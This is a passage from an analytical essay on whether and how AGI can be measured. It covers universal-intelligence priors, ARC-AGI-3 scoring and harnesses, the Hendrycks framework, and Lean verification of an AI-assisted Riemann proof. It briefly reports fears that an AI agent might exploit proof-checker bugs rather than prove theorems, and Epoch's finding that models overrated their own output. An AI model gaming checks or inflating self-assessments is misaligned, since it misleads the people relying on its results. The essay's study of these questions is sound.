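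Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved how much the choice of machine can matter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions to maximise expected reward under the same kind of weights. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence when measured with the machine it was designed for. When it is measured with a different machine, its score can be as close to zero as you like while other agents score close to 1. To prove this, they invent an environment where AIXI's first move leads to "hell", with no reward ever again, and any other first move leads to "heaven", with full reward forever. They then choose a machine that gives this environment almost all the weight.

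Leike and Hutter also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top Legg-Hutter intelligence score if the right reference machine is chosen to weight the environments. Their proof gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one particular policy, but never rewards it again if it departs from that policy. Departing is then almost never worth the risk. They call such a weighting a "dogmatic prior" and conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

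Any two agents that ever earn different rewards can be ranked in either order, depending on the machine. In the example, an agent that earned the full reward in both A and B would do at least as well as every rival on either machine. But Leike and Hutter show that no agent has this advantage over another across all computable environments. If one agent does better in some environment, there is another environment that rewards the other agent's choices and punishes the first agent's.

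The same paper also shows that an agent can score almost as well as AIXI by storing AIXI's early moves in a lookup table and doing anything at all afterwards. This works because Leike and Hutter's version of the measure gives very little weight to rewards in the distant future. The table would be impossibly large, like Ned Block's, but using one wouldn't lower the agent's score, because the formula measures only behaviour.

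One reply is that we should use a natural machine instead of these, which Leike and Hutter agree are unnatural. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the averaging process he used had no stable result. Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine. Someone would still have to choose the standard, and the rule would not exclude every bad case. For example, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy until its expected reward falls below one in a thousand. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the translator in one direction needs at most ten bits. Its length in the other direction depends partly on the complexity of the policy, which is very low for a policy such as "do nothing".

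A better reply is that the theorems prove only that some machines give perverse rankings, not that ordinary programming languages would lead to different rankings of ordinary agents. If the formula ranked a person above a chess program in each of a dozen common languages, it would be silly to reject the result because someone had designed a machine to reverse it. The formula could then be useful evidence, but people would still have to agree on which languages were ordinary.

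*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, we would need another reason to give simple environments more weight, whichever machine we used.

### Optimisation power

In a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that doesn't depend on the length of programs. List all the possible outcomes, rank them by how much the agent wants them, and count how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

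optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the best half of possible outcomes scores one bit, and each further bit halves the share of outcomes that would have been at least as good. An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

The measure needs a known preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best by the agent's own aims. Suppose there are 1,024 routes across a city and a driver takes the 512th quickest. The choice scores one bit if the driver wanted to save time, but ten bits if the driver wanted a beautiful view and this route was the prettiest. We can't work out the preferences from the outcome alone, because we could then assume that a stone that rolled down a hill preferred the exact spot where it stopped, and give it a perfect score.

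Optimisation power works well in chess because the rules rank the outcomes. Much of what people want from a general intelligence has no agreed ranking. Two people who disagree about which of two essays is better would give the same writer different numbers of bits. Someone must also decide how to count outcomes, for example whether two routes that differ by one side street are separate outcomes.

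A large number of bits in one field doesn't show general ability either, since a chess program can achieve that. Yudkowsky therefore described intelligence as efficient optimisation across many fields, taking into account the resources an agent uses.

### Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI-3

Efficiency is also central to the definition of intelligence that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. He distinguishes this from skill itself, because a developer can make a system skilled at a particular task by training it on enough data, so a high score may be weak evidence that the system can handle anything else. Chollet could therefore agree with Chen and colleagues that a slow learner may end up playing chess as well as a quick one, but he would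 say that the quick learner had shown more intelligence.

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests built on this idea. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The foundation's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, were puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They avoided language and specialised knowledge, so that training on large amounts of text would not help much.

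Models improved on these tests anyway, and the foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles was one reason. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched the number 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or explained which colour each number stood for. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC-related material, though it doesn't show that the model had seen the answers.

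ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The foundation made 25 games public and kept 110 private, and it designed the private games to be different so that practising on the public ones would help less. This is close to the automated dynamic test that Legg and Hutter wanted.

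A computer calculates the score by fixed rules. For each level the machine completes, the computer divides the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the machine took, caps the result at 1.15 and squares it. Later levels get more weight. In a game of five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

A machine that completes every level of every game but needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 per cent. Without the squaring it would score 50 per cent, and if the test counted only completed levels it would score 100. ARC Prize sensibly uses the squaring to separate nearly human efficiency from wasteful searching, but a reader who sees "25 per cent" could easily think that the machine failed most of the games.

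The human baseline involves similar choices. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed it. This is the basis for its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the environments. The baseline number of actions is roughly that of the middle performer among those who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in making the test look hard, but the estimate is plausible given how ARC Prize chose the games.

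ARC Prize also had to decide what efficiency means. It counts only moves in the game, with no limit on how long a machine can reason between them. Efficiency measured in money would be very different, as the results for GPT-6 Astra show.

### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.5 per cent. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference came mostly from the harness, the software that controls a model's memory, tools and number of attempts.

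ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the earlier conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model thinks.

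| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores are the best results from each column, at different levels of effort. At high effort the gap is 45 points. The effort setting changed Astra's score greatly with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, probably because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work the game out again before each move.

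OpenAI had made this argument in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record got too long. With those two settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize had good reason to be careful about harnesses. A research team at Duke University built one for three of the public games, and ARC Prize tried it on the others. On a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. On another game, the score was 0 with or without it. A harness like this can contain so much human problem-solving that the score partly measures the people who built it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules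 out software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost.

That is a reasonable rule, and under it Astra's 99.9 per cent is a legitimate score. The adapter also seems closer to the conditions of the human testers, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment before. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. If a law or contract had set a pass mark of 90 per cent without specifying the harness, Astra would have passed with the adapter and failed with the standard harness, with no human opinion involved in either score.

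Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" depends on whether efficiency is measured in actions or in money. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. But its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but repeated its earlier warning that a full score would not be proof of AGI. The test's games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Other companies followed quickly. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 99.09 per cent by November and Anthropic's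 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 97.72. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100 per cent with the provider adapter.

Faisal also reports that the team Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's separate competition for open-source systems with 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Entrants can design their systems for these particular games, so a high score doesn't show that a system could do anything else. ARC Prize is now working on its next test. It describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as a moving target, so each new version reflects its staff's opinion of what machines still lack.

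### Ten abilities with equal weights

ARC-AGI-3 tests one kind of ability in depth. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus, sets out a framework that covers a broader range of abilities. The framework is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent, and a system that scores 100 per cent counts as an AGI.

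| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

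Hendrycks and colleagues weighted ten abilities equally to give priority to breadth, but other weights would be just as easy to defend. If knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning count for 20 per cent each, and the other six abilities share the remaining 20 per cent, GPT-5 scores 79 per cent. If the three kinds of memory count for 20 per cent each instead, and the other seven abilities share the rest, it scores 44 per cent. The claim that GPT-5 is 57 per cent of the way to AGI therefore depends partly on the choice of weights.

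Two conclusions hold for any set of weights that gives every ability some weight. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. A system also needs full marks in all ten abilities to reach 100 per cent, so the weights affect how far away AGI appears to be but not whether a system has reached it.

Adding the scores together is a choice. A system that can't store new long-term memories could still score 90 per cent, although it would forget everything it learned on the job. If we multiplied the ten scores instead, GPT-5 would get zero.

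This framework still needs judges for the scoring. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a collection of tasks that anyone can assess by hand, not as an automatic test. Some tasks have definite answers, but others require assessors to judge whether a piece of writing is clear or a synthetic voice sounds natural. Assessors can use new questions and the best current tests, so developers cannot train for one fixed set. However, two careful assessors might give the same model different totals. The published scores stop at GPT-5, which is now several versions out of date, and adding a newer model means repeating the assessment.

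### A general factor in AI scores

The ten abilities come from statistics about people, and machines' abilities may not divide up in the same way. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that would be a rare medical case in a person.

In psychology, "general intelligence" describes a pattern in many people's test scores. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor, *g*, to explain it. Statisticians can find the combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people, typically 40 to 60 per cent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this method to language models, replacing people with models and mental tests with benchmarks. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90 per cent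 of the variation.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems that AI has general intelligence in the psychologists' sense, because progress over time could also produce it. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, so their scores on any two benchmarks tend to rise together. Fuel economy and stereo quality would also rise together in a sample of cars from 1970 to 2020, although neither causes the other. Krakauer points out this problem and adds that the models share much of their training data and that companies aim for the same benchmarks.

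Krakauer also used four benchmarks to compare models from different periods. The factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent after September 2024, when models designed for long chains of reasoning arrived. Krakauer suggests that AI abilities were becoming more specialised, but accepts that the later period includes too few models, only four, to confirm the change statistically. With four models, one factor must account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are.

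Even with much better data, a general factor could not serve as a criterion for AGI, because it describes how scores vary across a group of systems, not how able any one of them is. A hundred weak chatbots could have a very strong general factor if the slightly better ones were slightly better at every task.

### General relative to what?

Universal intelligence weights environments, ARC-AGI-3 weights levels and the Hendrycks score weights abilities. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that some choice of weights is unavoidable. Majumdar defines AGI relative to four things: a family of tasks, a task distribution (how likely each task is to come up), a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as time and computing power. Under this definition, an AGI must be competent across the distribution and have properties such as the ability to adapt and to transfer what it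 has learned. Majumdar holds that without these four specifications, the claim "this system is an AGI" is undefined rather than false.

It follows fairly directly from this definition that no notion of AGI is independent of the task distribution. Unless a system can do every task, we can choose a distribution made up mostly of tasks it fails. Someone who thinks that general intelligence is a single inner capacity rejects the definition, so the theorem will not persuade them. But the theorem applies to anyone who wants to establish AGI from test scores, and Leike and Hutter's work shows that including every computable environment doesn't avoid the problem.

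Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can make a system lose its status as an AGI. How much this matters depends on how the change is measured. One of the distances in the paper, total variation, measures how much probability moves from some tasks to others. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1 per cent of the probability can change the average score by at most one percentage point, so only a system within one percentage point of the pass mark could fail because of it. The paper also allows a distance that treats similar tasks as close together. Under that distance, replacing every question with a slightly reworded one can count as a small change, and a brittle system might then fail them all.

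One claim is that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case, including a procedure that the system runs on itself. The claim relies on an argument similar to Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has such a property.

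We can combine a capable agent with any computer program to build a new agent that runs the program first and starts work only if the program stops. The new agent is capable if and only if the program eventually stops. A perfect certifier of capable agents could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Majumdar's impossibility result applies to a certifier that must never misjudge any possible agent, given the agent's code and records of limited length from the agent's interactions with tasks. The result doesn't rule out reaching a correct verdict on one particular machine, or accepting a small chance of error. If each task has a time limit, an examiner can count any task unfinished by then as a failure. Testing the machine on a random sample of tasks then gives an estimate of its success rate with a known margin of error, but only for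 the distribution of tasks that the examiner chose.

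## Which results can be checked without a judge?

An examiner who samples tasks at random still needs a way to tell whether each answer is right. For some problems, a short computer program can check the answer, even if no person could have found it. These problems offer the best hope of doing without human judges, because a machine can show extraordinary ability on them and be scored without relying on anyone's opinion.

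### Finding and checking

A computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering the primes from their product is so hard that much of the world's encryption depends on that difficulty. The security company RSA once published a list of such products as challenges, and two of them were factored within 16 days in September 2026. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of the 260-digit RSA-260 on 3 September. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026), an entry for one of those factors in a database of notable primes, dates the previous record to February 2020. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 270-digit RSA-896 with the company's model Claude.

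Anyone can check Weis's answer. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number and its two factors, each 135 digits long. One factor ends in 919 and the other in 489. Since 919 × 489 = 449,391, the product must end in 391, and RSA-896 does. This check takes a minute on paper and would catch most mistakes. A computer can do the whole multiplication in far less than a second. Finding the factors by trying every possible divisor would take more than 10¹³⁴ divisions. The best methods are vastly quicker but still need a great deal of computing. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in both record attempts, AI agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

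Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, without trusting Weis, Anthropic or Claude, but the multiplication doesn't show who or what found them. Lu's post went viral, and Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, asked whether he had used just "good old pencil and paper". Ivezic reports that Lu had used Devin, Cognition's coding agent, but the factors would have had the same product if he had found them by hand.

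The answers to most mathematical problems cannot be checked by multiplying. A theorem about infinitely many numbers needs a proof, because no list of examples can cover them all, and a person or a program has to check every step of that proof.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for a person. People used to write these proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its AI agents produced in 11 days.

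Anthropic's Fermat proof and the Riemann proof both use Lean. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof against fixed rules. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, so they don't have to prove everything from scratch.

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the Riemann proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. In *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes his announcement: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis."

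Mathematicians usually take months to check a proof of this importance. They checked this one in about a day, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out. They had a procedure ready, because the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions about AI-written Lean code eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Adapted to this proof, they ask whether:

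1. the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis;
2. the code compiles, so that Lean can process all of it without errors;
3. the code proves that statement and not one that merely looks like it;
4. independent checkers accept the proof.

### Is the statement right?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Nobody could prove this false version, but a misstatement that was true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because a correct proof of it could be mistaken for a proof of Fermat's theorem.

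The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. It concerns the zeta function, which adds up 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and which mathematicians extend to other values of s, including complex numbers. Mathlib already contained a formal statement only a few lines long. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The usual zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign one.)

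Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this statement, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used judgement, as a jury would, but had several advantages over a jury. They were judging a few lines whose intended meaning every number theorist knows, they had no time limit, and Alpöge used their wording instead of his own.

The statements of other theorems are much harder for a reader to check. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem when Buzzard wrote, relied on more than 10,000 lines that were not yet in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math announced in Lean in October, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence for the statement's correctness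 was that Axiom's system had proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

A correct formal proof may not prove the main result of the paper it accompanies. About 290 of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture itself had been checked.

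Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that no program could check, even in principle, whether a formal statement matches the question mathematicians have in mind. A program can compare two formal statements, so it would first need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to ask whether that version was faithful. The regress stops only when a person judges that some formal text means what people intended. Kallel and El Louadi take the basic argument from the philosopher James Fetzer, who made it in 1988 about computer programs and the physical machines that run them.

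Kallel and El Louadi also measured how much is left to read. For ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, the proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statements contained 218 definitions of their own, and a reader had to compare each with its standard meaning. OpenAI's files recorded the work as reviewed by AI agents. Four weeks later, mathematicians were still arguing about whether one of the ten proofs settled its conjecture, although its formal statement is only 223 lines long.

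Careful people also make mistakes when they translate a theorem into a formal statement. The Kepler proof bounds how densely spheres can fill a large ball, with an error term of c divided by the ball's radius. The intended theorem uses the same c for every arrangement of spheres. The formal version let c depend on the arrangement, which is a weaker claim, and no proof checker could have detected the mistake.

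The regress argument shows that at least one human judgement has to remain, but not that it must be hard. People can also test a definition mechanically by proving familiar facts from it, such as that the zeta function at 2 equals π²/6. Someone still has to choose the facts and recognise them as the right ones, but almost any mathematician can do that, whereas few can audit a long definition from a specialised field.

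### Does the code prove it?

Compiling code needs no mathematical judgement, but it can need a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without an error, using the coding tool Claude Code to run the checks. Within a day, dozens of other people reported the same result.

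A library that compiles may still prove the wrong theorem. An author could redefine a familiar name somewhere in 17 million lines, so that "Riemann hypothesis" no longer referred to the Riemann hypothesis. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and used only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that this statement matched the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files in use were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

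Another way to cheat would be to assume something equivalent to the conclusion. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the Riemann proof depends only on the three axioms that mathematicians using Lean normally accept.

### Who checks the checkers?

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a flaw that let several versions of Lean accept an invalid proof, including the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. The flaw has since been repaired.

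One precaution is to use several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they don't share the same bug. Sutherland ran the exported proof through nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, which accepted it after 28 minutes. A third checker, lean4lean, accepted every file. But a fault in Lean's logic could affect every checker, since they are all meant to implement the same rules.

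Joachim Breitner, a developer at the organisation that maintains Lean, therefore set out to build a proof checker and prove that it works. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) gives two reasons why this was urgent. AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people feared that an AI agent asked for a proof might exploit such a bug because that was easier than proving the theorem. Breitner considered the second danger theoretical and had never seen an agent try this unless asked to.

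The result was con-leche. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, describes the guarantee that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that the accepted definitions and theorems can all be interpreted as true statements about sets. If set theory is consistent, con-leche cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

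The guarantee covers con-leche's own code but not the compiler that turns the code into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same procedure. The versions of both checkers that came with Lean could not process the Riemann proof because it used a kind of definition they did not yet support. A newer version of con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes.

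This checking is somewhat circular, because Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof that it is reliable, under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, and people then used con-leche to check the Riemann proof, which Claude had also helped to write. But a false proof would get through only if the official kernel had missed an error in con-leche, that error affected the Riemann proof, and the checkers written by other people also failed on it. This is possible, but much less likely than a tired referee overlooking a mistake.

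An example of ordinary refereeing came the same week. On 20 November the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had already spent months on it, but within about eight hours several readers had told Vakil of problems that AI models had helped them find (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

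A formal proof also avoids a weakness of the long private conversation that Shieber analysed, which convinces only the person who chose the questions. Anyone can download the Riemann proof and recheck it in less than four minutes on a machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 processor threads. People without such a machine still rely on those who have one, but they can choose among many strangers who are motivated to find a mistake.

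### Correct, but not understood

De Toffoli and Duede deny that the Riemann result is a proof, partly because of how they define the word, but they also have a more serious argument. They write that a traditional proof gives you a reason to believe a theorem without relying on testimony, because in principle you can go through the proof yourself. It also used to be nearly impossible to prove a theorem without understanding why it was true. Nobody can understand the Riemann result's 17 million lines by reading them, so most of us believe the theorem because we have heard that programs accepted it.

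Many mathematicians share this concern. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis, as saying that "a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding." It also quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians usually want understanding, not a collection of answers. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding a result means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could work it out again from the idea.

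*On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians* answers similar complaints about the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem by distinguishing being convinced of a claim from understanding its proof. It notes that most mathematicians use plenty of results that they don't really understand. The complaint that a proof without understanding is of no interest is separate from the complaint that it has a gap. According to *Epistemic Value of Proof*, a formally correct proof can teach us nothing, and one with errors can still teach us a good deal.

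This reply seems right. Proving the theorem and explaining it are separate achievements, and by 21 November only the proof was complete. Work on the explanation has begun. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, traces the argument back to thirteen claims that it does not yet prove in ordinary mathematical language. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter version of the Lean proof, which six checkers accepted. It is about 76,000 lines long, less than half a per cent of the original length.

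A mechanical check is enough if the criterion for intelligence is proving hard theorems. If the criterion is understanding them, somebody has to ask the machine for an explanation and decide whether it is a good one, since no program can yet certify that an explanation is deep. The mathematician Emily Riehl told Science Friday that an oracle which only sorted theorems into true and false would leave mathematicians unsatisfied, because they want a proof to explain something deep.

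### From one theorem to general intelligence

The Riemann proof is free of the contamination that makes many test scores hard to interpret, because nobody had a proof that could have leaked into Claude's training data. It is therefore very strong evidence that an AI system can take part in original mathematics at the highest level, but weaker evidence of general intelligence.

Yates expects us to look back on the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Even if that is true, the proof shows ability in only one domain. Because computers can check proofs, developers can train a model on problem after problem and reward it automatically for each correct proof, which they can't do for comforting a friend or running a school. The results that can be checked without a judge therefore come disproportionately from the areas where machines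 have had the best training. If we counted only those results, we would overestimate how able machines are in general.

A reader who sees only correct proofs also can't tell how many attempts failed. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's count of 377 results in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly nine in ten produced nothing that OpenAI released. Human mathematicians would have done far worse on the same list.

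The next difficulty is deciding how much credit belongs to Alpöge, who guided Claude for months. Lean gives the same result whether Alpöge had the ideas and Claude did the work, or Claude had the ideas and Alpöge recognised the good ones. A complete record of their conversations would help, but people would have to read it and divide the credit. The argument also draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to one specialist quoted in Quanta, and people wrote nearly all of that.

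An experiment could measure the collaborator's share better than a reading of the record. Researchers could give the same model the same problem with guidance from an expert, from an amateur and from no one, and score each attempt with a mechanical check. They would have to do this while the problem was still open, because a later model may have learned the published proof in training, as is now possible with the Riemann proof. The Clay Institute has a similar problem deciding who should get its prize. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said "We haven't decided" and noted that the rules date from before AI. Programs confirmed the theorem within a day, but two weeks later a committee was still considering who, if anyone, had won.

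Finally, it can be unclear which system did the work. Five days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a proof, with a formal version in Lean, that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. The timing made the proof look like Astra's work, but the AGI Society noted that a stronger internal model had found it and Astra had formalised it.

The Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model, while the published test scores are Astra's, so combining them describes a machine that nobody had tested. Outsiders had no scores for the internal model on office work or unfamiliar games. It is reasonable to guess that this stronger model would match Astra at most other tasks, but the proof doesn't confirm that.

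Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof does not correspond to OpenAI's written one. The theorem can still be true and the Lean proof valid. But if they are right, the computer did not check the argument that OpenAI credited to the internal model, and Astra may have done more than translate.

### Success in the world

Success in mathematics can't show that a system has broad abilities, so we might look at how machines do in ordinary work. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed this in his 2005 paper *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* His employment test requires AI to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay, and measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach, as an employer trains a new recruit, rather than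 a separate program for each job.

The employment test requires someone to decide whether the machine's work is acceptable, and many jobs have no mechanical check for this. Its strengths are that it covers thousands of different activities that nobody designed to suit a machine, and that employers lose money if they hire a bad worker. It also avoids the question of whether a machine thinks.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

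Automatic scores would not have shown the gap that grading found between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Epoch could not have left the grading to the models either, because they rated their own output above better work by people.

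One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and Epoch's staff were judging machines that might one day do their jobs. A fairer trial would hide which work came from a person. Even so, the trial is closer to Nilsson's idea than most benchmarks are, and it needed judges where a benchmark would have used an answer key.

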